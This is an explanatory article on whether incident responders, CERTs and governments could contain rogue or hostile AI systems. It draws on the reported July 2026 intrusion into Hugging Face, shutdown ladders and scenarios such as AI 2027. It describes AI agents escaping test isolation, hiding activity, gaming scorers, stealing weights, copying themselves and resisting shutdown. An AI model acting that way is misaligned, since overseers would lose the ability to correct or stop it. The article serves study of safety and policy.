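# Whether emergency response organisations can contain rogue or hostile AI systems

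## Rogue AI, hostile AI and the organisations that would respond

Emergency response to a rogue or hostile AI system means noticing that it is doing harm, stopping it and repairing the damage. Most of this work would fall to existing responders: security staff in companies, engineers at cloud and network providers, national computer emergency teams and, for the largest events, governments. They have decades of practice against human intruders and computer viruses, but experts disagree on whether that would be enough against software that plans its own actions and can run in many places at once. The debate has included a real case since July 2026, when, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI models under test got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and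 data for other developers.

### What makes a system rogue or hostile

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row without a person approving each one. It can write and run programs, send messages and log in to other computers. A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of those responsible for it, in ways they did not intend. It need not be malicious or aware. For example, an agent is rogue if it breaks into another firm's server because the server holds something useful for its task. A hostile AI (some writers prefer "adversarial AI") is an AI system that people direct to attack others, as when a criminal group uses an agent to break into hospitals' computers and demand ransoms.

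In the first hours, a victim's security team may be unable to tell a rogue system from a hostile one, and would respond in much the same way to either. Other organisations can do more about a hostile system because it has operators. Police can arrest them, governments can threaten them with sanctions, and banks and hosting firms can cut off their accounts. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University study, examines whether US authorities could cut an AI system's electricity. It separates loss of control from misuse and ordinary failure because in the latter two cases there is an owner whom authorities can order to act.

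The developer of a rogue system usually wants it stopped as badly as the victim does, and can hand over logs and switch off whatever is still within reach. The developer can no longer help once the system is running on machines that the developer cannot access. A system can also start under someone's direction and later stop following it. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations. The agent then breaks into a few hundred organisations and hides this from the firm, so arresting the firm's managers would not stop it.

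*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared a range of definitions and found that the two with the broadest backing conflict. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes any loss of the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, while the 2025 International AI Safety Report includes only cases with no clear path to regaining control. A coding agent that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions would arguably meet the European definition, but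 it would not meet the report's because people regained control easily.

The 2026 edition of the safety report seems to have moved somewhat towards the middle. In its summary of the report, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, writes that regaining control may be expensive or even impossible. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the report's conditions for losing control include systems developing the ability to evade oversight and carry out long-term plans.

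Stix and colleagues propose a grading that is more useful to a responder, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. They place the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in economic damage, the inflation-adjusted threshold at which a 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. They present these boundaries as approximate. Strict loss of control cannot, by definition, be contained, so responders could help mostly by keeping events below that level.

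Such an event might begin with a rogue deployment, which METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) defines as a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For the report, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside those companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring measures. METR expected their robustness to increase substantially in the following months, which have now passed.

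### The steps of incident response

Incident response is the organised work of detecting, assessing, containing, removing and recovering from a security failure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The guide uses a legal definition of an incident as anything that endangers information or computer systems "without lawful authority", or that breaks the law, security rules or acceptable-use rules. This definition does not require a human attacker, so it covers a break-in by an AI agent.

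Suppose an accountant types her password into a fake login page. In the detection stage, monitoring software flags a login to her account from a country she has never visited. To assess the alert, a security analyst phones her, learns that she is at her desk, declares an incident and checks which files the intruder has opened. To contain the damage, he locks the account and ends every open session. This blocks the intruder's route in but doesn't repair the damage. Eradication takes longer. The analyst finds a second account that the intruder created as a way back in, deletes it, and searches other machines for other ways back in. During recovery, the company gives the accountant a new password, restores altered files from a clean backup and monitors the account for some weeks.

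The gap between containment and eradication is wider with an AI system. Containment means stopping the system from spreading or doing further harm, whether or not it has been removed. Eradication means removing every running copy and every means of return. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for affected machines can let an incident continue indefinitely on targets that nobody is watching. Software that can copy itself may be able to start again from one missed machine.

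Responders also have to choose when to cut off an intruder. Doing so at once limits the harm, while watching for a time can show where else the intruder has been. Nelson and colleagues accept that some organisations will watch, but caution that the delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access. The key measure is response time, the total time needed for detection, recognition, decision and execution, from the first harmful action until the system stops. In 2012, when NIST issued the previous version of its guide, teams usually finished response and recovery for ordinary incidents within a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

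Governments have begun to adapt the incident response sequence to AI. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency listed ten voluntary practices for rogue agent incidents. The practices run from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting.

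### Companies that can act directly

The developer's security team has the most direct power over a system. It can pause agents, revoke their credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let them into other systems) and take a model out of service, but it has no power over systems outside its own company. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI responders who receive an alert must now pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

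The victim's team can unplug its machines, lock its accounts and block traffic at the edge of its network. It cannot access the machines the attack comes from, and the law in most countries forbids it to try. Sometimes it also needs permission to shut down its employer's critical services. Nelson and colleagues note that this decision may rest with the organisation's leadership, and advise organisations to write down which roles have the authority to disconnect or shut down equipment.

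Cloud providers rent out the computers on which much of the harmful activity would take place, so they can close a customer's account or stop the machines. They may also notice an attack before any single victim does, because they can see activity across many customers. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider authorising cloud and internet providers to contain certain incidents automatically on their behalf. Without such an agreement, a provider may hesitate to switch off a paying customer based only on someone else's report.

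Colgan and colleagues arrange the available actions as a ladder, which ends with the costliest and least precise.

| Action | Who can take it | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the system | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching carefully enough |
| Disconnect from the network voluntarily; revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
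| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Compel network disconnection | Network carriers, internet exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Many private parties have to act, one missed path is a problem, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited |
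| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

These failures need not be independent. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause several at once by deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

### CERTs and governments

The powers in the table belong to many separate organisations. Connecting them is the job of computer emergency response teams (CERTs), which coordinate the response to computer security incidents for a company, a sector or a country. Many of these teams are called computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs) instead, because Carnegie Mellon University holds "CERT" as a trademark.

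CERTs began after the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer without anyone steering it. Written by a Cornell graduate student, it started spreading on 2 November 1988. Within hours it had infected an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Nobody had the job of responding. According to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*, two computer scientists at the US defence research agency DARPA led the response over 72 hours, while people at several universities took the program apart to learn what it did. The worm had clogged the network so badly that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away.

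The first CERT opened at Carnegie Mellon on 14 November. DARPA (1988) announced it a month later and gave it a coordinating role, reasoning that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house to respond alone. The precedent is encouraging up to a point, because an improvised group did contain the worm. But the worm exploited four fixed weaknesses, so responders knew what to repair once they understood it. An AI agent could look for other ways in after responders closed those four.

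National CERTs now issue early warnings, coordinate the response to significant incidents and act as the contact point for their foreign counterparts. Their powers vary widely. In *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a policy brief from the UN's disarmament research institute, Dominioni and Hinkel (2025) found no agreed definition of a national team. Without a formal legal arrangement, a team depends on other organisations to share information voluntarily, and lack of trust is a problem everywhere. By their count, 96% of European countries have a national team, compared with 87% in Asia, 71% in the Americas, 59% in Africa and 43% in Oceania.

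AI security institutes are government bodies that test advanced models. In April 2026 the British institute found that two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, could carry out simulated network intrusions from start to finish without human help. During an emergency, an institute could advise a CERT on what a given system can do, but other organisations own the machines that would need to be disconnected.

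Civil emergency agencies deal with consequences. If an AI system disables a hospital's records or a town's water supply, they can bring in generators, tankers and staff before anyone has established the cause. Armed forces have cyber units that can act inside networks abroad and, at the extreme, weapons that could destroy a data centre or its power supply. Using either on another country's territory without its consent risks a conflict with that country.

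### Three situations and three views

How much these organisations could do depends above all on where the system is running. The easiest case is a system running on its developer's machines, because one company owns the hardware and the logs and has the authority to stop everything, perhaps with a kill switch, meaning any mechanism built in advance to stop an AI system quickly. Even then, as Axios notes, there is no single plug to pull, because a powerful system runs across many computers. Containment also depends on staff noticing and acting before the system does serious harm or gets out. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI systems can do.

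Containment is harder when the system has reached other organisations' machines, by breaking in or renting computing power. Every machine still has an owner who can switch it off, but the owners have to learn of the problem, believe it and act at roughly the same time. Some of them may be competitors or subject to different laws. Containment then depends on whether they can coordinate faster than the system moves between them.

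In the hardest situation, copies of an AI system keep themselves running across the world. To do this, the system would need its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have produced it. They also concede that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order. The question is whether anyone could find and remove every copy and, if not, whether responders could limit the damage for as long as copies remained.

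There are three views on whether a rogue or hostile AI could be contained. The most pessimistic is that people would lack the time and the means to stop a capable system. Axios reported that several Anthropic researchers had warned in September 2026 that rogue AI could end up destroying humanity. Others hold that ordinary security practice is enough, since an AI intruder needs accounts, machines and network connections like any other. In a similar spirit, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies advise organisations to anticipate what could go wrong with AI agents and to monitor them. The third view is that the outcome depends on preparation. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and they want developers to decide how they would escalate an alarm and to practise it regularly.

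## The case that people would lack the time and the means

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On leaving, Coxon wrote that the people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the risk of this above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which means ensuring that an AI far more capable than people has aims compatible with theirs. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising such systems, wrote that concern tends to rise with seniority.

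According to The South First, Coxon expects superhuman systems that can "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. Critics reply that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. VandeHei and Allen take the warnings seriously but concede that outsiders cannot validate them and that nobody is describing an imminent threat. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems of the time incapable of causing a loss of control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. The report came out before the July intrusion into Hugging Face.

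The percentages are weak evidence about whether containment would fail. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the risk at 10% to 20% but calls any such number a wild guess. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers cited by Fortune (2026), the typical respondent gave 5% to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified losing control of AI. All these figures cover a long series of events in which failed containment is only one step, so the argument that containment would fail has to be judged on its own reasoning.

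Proponents of this view argue that a sufficiently capable system would hide its aims until people could no longer resist, act faster than they can deliberate, run in many copies and anticipate the plan for stopping it. They add that society would by then depend on the systems it had to switch off, and that people might not get a second attempt.

### Hiding until resistance would fail

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a scenario in which long experience leads people to trust smarter AI. Driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians, but the accidents become rarer as engineers make the software smarter, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A research team then tests a general-purpose AI in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and lets it out after its behaviour inspires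 more confidence as its intelligence grows. The AI then makes what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak becomes strong enough to strike without warning and pursue its own goals.

If a system can work out that its operators will retrain it or shut it down for misbehaving, it has a reason to behave well whatever its aims are, malicious or not. A safe system and a dangerous one therefore look the same in testing. That reason no longer applies once the system can resist its operators, and the Alignment Forum's entry on the *Treacherous Turn* lists gaining this ability among the causes of a change from good behaviour to bad.

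Bostrom also describes versions in which the AI does not aim to survive. It might accept shutdown because it expects the developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might even malfunction in an interesting way, so that the engineers who examine the failure trust their next design more. In another version, the AI has nothing to hide at first. Its goal is to make its sponsor happy, and it is helpful and charming until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. It then keeps quiet about the idea until nobody can stop it.

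Responders cannot begin any step of incident response until someone detects the incident. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect a smarter-than-human AI to wait until it can escape onto the internet, and they doubt that the company running it would notice when it gained that ability.

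Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, compares Bostrom's reasoning about the treacherous turn to sceptical theism. Sceptical theists hold that apparently pointless suffering is no evidence against God, because God may have reasons that people cannot grasp. In the same way, the treacherous turn makes an AI's good behaviour worthless as evidence of safety. If so, one can conclude either that nobody should build such systems or that the argument proves too much. Researchers who can inspect a model's internal workings can partly avoid this problem, since they need not rely on behaviour alone.

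Despite the alarm of September, Marks has also given a reason to think that concealment would fail at first. In a comment that readers quoted under Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Marks wrote that AI systems may begin to deceive people before they can do it competently. That would leave some chances to catch them and learn. The July intrusion fits this fairly well. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who helped to investigate it, says in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the agents turned their attention to the system that would score them and might catch them cheating. They had a motive to conceal what they did, yet they left more than 70,000 messages and files for investigators to read, which a more capable system might not do.

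### Acting faster than people deliberate

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025, quantifies the difference in speed. In the story, a company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model, Agent-4, at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does about a year of human thinking every week. At that rate, the 30 minutes that OpenAI now gives its responders to identify a false alarm would allow each copy 25 hours of thought. A board that took a weekend to decide would allow each copy more than three months.

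However, a system that thinks fast cannot always act fast. By the scenario's estimate, all this labour would speed up progress in AI algorithms only about 50-fold, because experiments still have to wait for computing power. A system that needs a delivery or a reply from a person has to wait as long as anyone else. Attacks on computer networks have fewer such delays, so speed matters most there.

Oliver Sourbut's *Un-unpluggability* focuses more on how fast a system gains power. It grew out of a visit to the British foreign ministry, where officials asked whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. Sourbut answers that if a system goes from harmless to dangerous quickly enough, even people who have an off switch won't use it in time. Foresight can make up for slow reactions, just as detecting a meteorite early gives people longer to prepare. Sourbut thinks quicker shutdown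 mechanisms would help only a little.

Others expect events to move more slowly. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, writes in its *Q&A* (2026) that loss of control would probably not happen overnight. Yudkowsky responds in *Irretrievability* that a gradual event can still move too fast for the people reacting to it. Before the Second World War, French planners expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would have left time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans advanced gradually, one battalion after another, but still too fast for the French to respond in time.

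### Many copies and a plan it can foresee

Even an AI system that nobody suspects of anything may be hard to switch off completely, because companies run so many copies. Steve Newman's late 2023 essay for Second Thoughts, *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, considers GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Stopping it would have meant turning off ChatGPT, several services for outside programmers and an unknown number of internal experiments, spread over data centres around the world. Microsoft ran the model separately, so it would have had to act too. Newman also recalls that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay 16 hours after its release in 2016, because users had taught it to write offensive messages, and accidentally turned it back on a week later.

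Engineers design this persistence on purpose. Sourbut points out that they treat any single point of failure as a serious flaw and build services to keep running when a machine loses power. A responder then has to find and stop each part of the system. With an ordinary service, the company's own records at least show where most of the parts are.

A rogue system might leave copies of itself in places that no one has a record of. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that by the time the operators noticed an escape, the AI might have moved to a rogue state's data centre or worked out how to run smaller versions of itself on stolen computers. The Spectator's summary of their book describes copying as the step after which people could no longer switch the system off. It is not known whether such copies could stay hidden and keep themselves running. *AI 2027* does not consider escape the most likely route,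 because someone might eventually notice it and the AI has more to gain by staying where people trust it. It acknowledges that this could be wrong, for instance if an AI found it hard to make sure that its successor would share its goals.

The pessimists also expect an AI to study the response in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a superintelligent adversary would know its own weaknesses, and ours, better than we do. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, an early 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, an AI foresees that its developer may shut it down and prepares for this. Government tests of its alignment give results that human scientists find ambiguous, and by the time the president orders the company to stop every copy, another copy already exists abroad.

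But an AI that knows a plan may still be unable to defeat it. If it expects someone to cut its power, for example, it still needs somewhere else to run. Foresight helps the AI most when the plan depends on surprise or on software that the AI can alter. Cotra worries that such weaknesses will keep turning up. She told Axios that developers can strengthen their test environments, but that their agents will be much more capable in six months and, if the agents have the same motives, will look hard for holes. She calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle".

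### Able to switch it off, but unwilling

Others accept that the switch would work but doubt that anyone would use it, partly because people may come to depend on AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, warns that people may one day be no more able to turn off their AI systems than to turn off the internet. *AI 2027* imagines senior officials for whom losing their AI adviser would feel like losing a laptop and a best friend at once. Sourbut notes that shutting down a system harms the people who rely on it, which gives them a reason to resist, and that it becomes unclear who the "we" in "we could unplug it" is. Sourbut thinks the first serious resistance may come as much from emotional attachment to AI companions as from economic need.

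Newman argues that people are reluctant to switch off an AI system because doing so hurts shareholders and customers immediately, while the benefit, a lower chance of an uncertain disaster, is shared among everyone on Earth. Acting in time also prevents the disaster that would have proved the action necessary. If NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, there would have been no explosion to show that cold weather was dangerous. Each delay can also seem reasonable. In 2022 NASA kept its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it would have upset the schedule. By the time the forecast left no doubt about a hurricane, it was too late to move the rocket.

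Doubtful evidence makes it easier to defend delaying action against an AI system. In the scenario *AI 2027*, monitoring finds signs that Agent-4 is working against its developer, and safety staff ask the company to stop using it. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. An oversight committee of company leaders and officials votes six to four to continue, which eventually leads to human extinction in the story. In an alternative ending, the committee votes six to four against continuing. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when models at real companies were observed planning to steal their own weights, the developers dismissed each incident, saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived.

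Newman's main example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had the formal power to do it, but Altman was back within days. His removal had threatened a share sale that valued the company at a reported $86 billion and was about to pay senior employees millions of dollars each. A reader of the essay draws the opposite lesson, arguing that many people supported the board at first because they assumed it had a good reason, and turned against it only when it failed to give one. Responders with clear evidence might therefore fare better, but a deceptive system would try to withhold that evidence.

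Some newer evidence counts against the claim that companies would never stop. Fortune reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. Still, pausing a training run is easier than withdrawing a product, because no customer loses a service. Newman would move the shutdown decision from the developer to an independent body, like the range safety officer who can destroy a rocket that veers off course. He also recommends clear criteria, rehearsals and keeping advanced AI out of critical systems. Even with these measures, he considers shutdown a very questionable plan.

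### When a failure may be final

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability* concerns projects in which a bad enough mistake prevents any further attempt. One example is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA's engineers had designed to accept software updates by radio after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. They never regained contact, so they could not send a correction. An emergency team would be in a similar position if an AI disabled the monitoring or communications that the team needed in order to respond.

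Containment is considerably less likely to succeed if responders get only one attempt. If a plan has a 70% chance of working, three independent attempts give about a 97% chance of at least one success. Yudkowsky adds that practice on weaker systems is an imperfect guide, because researchers can safely experiment only on AI that cannot kill them. Similarly, lending someone ten dollars does not show whether they can be trusted with a billion, since they can tell when stealing would be worthwhile.

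Readers discussing the essay quote three other researchers who put more weight on early failures. Paul Christiano expects to learn a lot about alignment from trial and error. Joe Carlsmith points out that people can still learn from failures short of catastrophe, including by catching an AI trying to take over. Marks makes a similar point in the remark about clumsy early deception. Yudkowsky does not deny that such lessons exist, but he doubts they would be enough. The two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems would apply to stronger ones, and neither has a way to measure that.

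The premise that people would lack the time and the means to respond holds only for the most severe incidents. Responders have contained serious computer attacks, and learned from them, for decades. A rogue system that shut down a few hospitals would be a disaster, but people could still repair the damage and change their plans. However, a moderate disaster like this might not come before a catastrophic one.

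### Which premises carry the conclusion

One can test the argument by comparing people's response time with the time the system needs to put a copy beyond their reach or do irreversible damage. People succeed if their response time is shorter. Concealment delays detection, doubt and cost slow the decision, and each additional copy adds to the work of carrying it out. A faster system also needs less time to act.

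Speed alone is therefore not enough. A system that thinks a million times faster than a person still cannot get a copy out if it runs on one machine, with no network connection and nobody it can persuade to help. A technician can unplug it after an hour or after a month. *AI 2027* itself accepts that speed has limits. In December 2027 the model that succeeds Agent-4 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug", and the killing does not begin until mid-2030.

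If an AI system copies itself without hiding the copies, responders who can reach the machines can eventually shut down every copy, though the work will take a long time. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, about half a million copies of Agent-4 are running when the committee votes to slow down. The company cuts off the shared memory they use to coordinate and questions some of them separately. Having many copies helps the investigators in this case, because the copies cannot agree on a story and give contradictory answers. The company then shuts them all down.

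A system that can both hide and copy itself is far more dangerous. Someone who finds one hidden copy does not know how many others there are, and removing it may warn the rest. If the copies could also get computing power for as long as they needed it, the pessimists would be right about any system able and motivated to do great harm.

The first ending of *AI 2027* reaches the same result through concealment and dependence. Governments willingly give the AI factories, robots and weapons, so it does not have to escape. Sourbut says that any one of several properties, such as speed, redundancy or people's dependence on the system, could make a system impossible to unplug. But speed seems insufficient unless it includes a rapid gain in power, and dependence seems insufficient if people are prepared to accept the harm from shutting the system down.

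Both of these routes require the concealment to survive every check from the time the system first had something to hide, and across all the copies that knew about it. In the scenario, monitoring does catch Agent-4, but AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is very plausible that real monitoring would not.

### Prevention and the ability to halt

People who accept the argument usually want to prevent the emergency rather than improve emergency teams. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set out its preferred policy in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) and restated it in its April 2026 *Summary* of that report. The policy is to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional arrangements that would let humanity shut down dangerous AI systems and projects anywhere. According to openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon of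 MIRI told Canadian members of parliament that building it would not mean shutting down all AI development. It would give governments the ability to restrict the most powerful general systems if they had the political will, which Bourgon said they certainly lack at present.

MIRI wants governments to start now because the arrangements could take years to build. A serious accident might persuade governments to use the switch, but MIRI warns that such a "warning shot" may never come. After the switch was used, MIRI would probably want a long-term halt to work on the most advanced models, lasting until researchers understood them well enough to make them safe. Work on narrower AI, such as medical AI, could continue. To verify compliance, inspectors would monitor the specialised chips that advanced AI requires. This is practical while few companies can make the chips, but it would become much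 harder if many more could.

The institute also rejected three other courses. If the United States raced to build superintelligence first, it would risk losing control of it, even if it won. Leaving decisions mostly to companies, as governments do now, would do nothing to prevent loss of control. Countries could instead threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects, but that might start a war, and countries might still build dangerous systems for economic reasons.

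MIRI staff have since drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe uses. MIRI (2026) repeated in May that anyone who builds superhuman AI with present methods will most likely cause a catastrophe. One can accept Hubinger's "more than 10%" without holding a view nearly that bleak. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

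Hesitation, one of the problems that motivate the policy, could also delay it. If a company would hesitate to switch off a single profitable product on doubtful evidence, governments may hesitate much longer before halting a whole industry, particularly if they suspect a rival of cheating. MIRI's partial answer is that countries can build the off switch before they agree on whether to use it, and that it would also be useful against terrorism and other misuse. The off switch would have to be ready before a dangerous system escaped, because halting further development would not stop copies that are already running.

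## The case that ordinary security practice can contain it

People who think ordinary security practice is enough argue that an AI system depends on resources other people control. It is software, so it needs a computer to run on, and to act on other machines it needs network access and credentials that work there. The people who own or issue these resources can take them away. On this view, a rogue AI is in much the same position as a human intruder, and security staff have long experience of denying intruders what they need.

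Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as its ability to change its environment, and they accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. In the usual account of the danger, growing capability brings power, and power leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can keep a capable system from gaining power, so they try to ensure that it would use that power well. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this effort will work and would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful.

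### Limits that do not depend on motive

Most of the tools Narayanan and Kapoor propose are older than modern AI. Under the principle of least privilege, each user or program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that answers customers' billing questions needs to read invoices, but not to delete them or open the staff's email. A circuit breaker stops operations automatically when activity crosses a safety threshold, such as when an account requests thousands of files in a minute. Engineers can also make actions reversible and log activity for others to inspect. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action. They expect that the reviewer would end up approving actions without checking them, or that a less careful competitor would win the business.

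Such limits avoid the problem that Bostrom's treacherous turn creates for testing, which is that good behaviour may reveal little about a system's aims. An agent without permission to delete invoices cannot delete them, whether it is malicious, confused or waiting for a better time to act.

The essay also contains a weaker argument, that organisations will trust AI with important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. This would catch clumsy systems, but a deceptive one would deliberately pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, advances in AI make deception easier to detect, and many of the defences are outside the model.

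The larger difficulty is that the owners of computers and accounts may not know they are supplying a rogue system. An agent with a stolen password has the same access as the password's owner, and a cloud company may keep renting machines to a false customer who pays on time. Organisations also have a reason to give agents generous access, because it makes the agents more useful. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) uses the term "delegated discretion" for an agent's freedom to choose how it pursues an assignment. OpenAI gave its agents a lot of this discretion in the July test, after training them to persist with difficult tasks.

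Few companies seem ready to set such limits. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites a Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter made at least moderate use of agents, but only one in five said they had a mature way of governing them.

### Failed containment or a rogue AI

Several security specialists blame the July intrusion on poor containment. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey says the system did what OpenAI had asked, by cheating, and did not run amok. Joshua Saxe, who previously worked on AI security at Meta, admits to not knowing the details of the set-up but thinks OpenAI should probably have found a way to "air gap" the test, which means running it on machines with no connection to the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks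 OpenAI neither isolated nor monitored the test particularly well.

Legal and policy writers draw a different lesson from the same facts. Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics, writes in *The ‘WarGames’ problem* (Mapping Ignorance, 2026) that only humans go rogue, and that developers who do not specify what software may do should expect it to try anything that serves its objective. Singh objects that talk of "going rogue" presents the agents' autonomy as the cause of the breach and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that allowed it. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues add in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (2026) that this language could hinder the inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They fear that an inquiry into the model's behaviour would overlook managers'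 decisions.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer and Suhendra, 2026) gives a philosophical reason for rejecting the word "rogue". It argues that a truly general intelligence would reconsider an instruction once carrying it out became absurd, that language models cannot do this, and that the incidents therefore show the limits of their generality. On this view, an AI that could outwit everyone yet never question a foolish goal would be a contradiction. However, a system can do a lot of damage without being generally intelligent, as the Morris worm did when it disabled much of the early internet.

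Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, partly disagrees with Woodward. Hobbhahn told Scientific American that the agent was rogue in the sense that it did something its developers clearly had not intended, and that breaking into another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Much of this dispute is about the word "rogue", since a rogue system need not have malicious goals. OpenAI's account of the causes includes misaligned behaviour in training and difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way to stop, as well as gaps in its safeguards.

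Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, place themselves between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They write that safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Poor isolation and misalignment can both be causes, because the agents had to look for a way out and there had to be one to find. A proper air gap would solve the problem if poor isolation were the only cause, but if agents will keep looking for holes, every barrier also has to hold against their more capable successors.

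The security that AI companies ordinarily practised was not enough to prevent the incidents, even at firms with a great deal of expertise. Saxe says that the test itself was "totally normal" and that the industry has run similar ones for years. Saxe attributes the difference to the models' capability. OpenAI was not the only company affected. According to Desai, Anthropic's Claude broke into four companies' systems in 2026 and Google's Gemini into three. Measures that security engineers already know could still plausibly be enough if companies applied them thoroughly.

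### Resilience outside the AI companies

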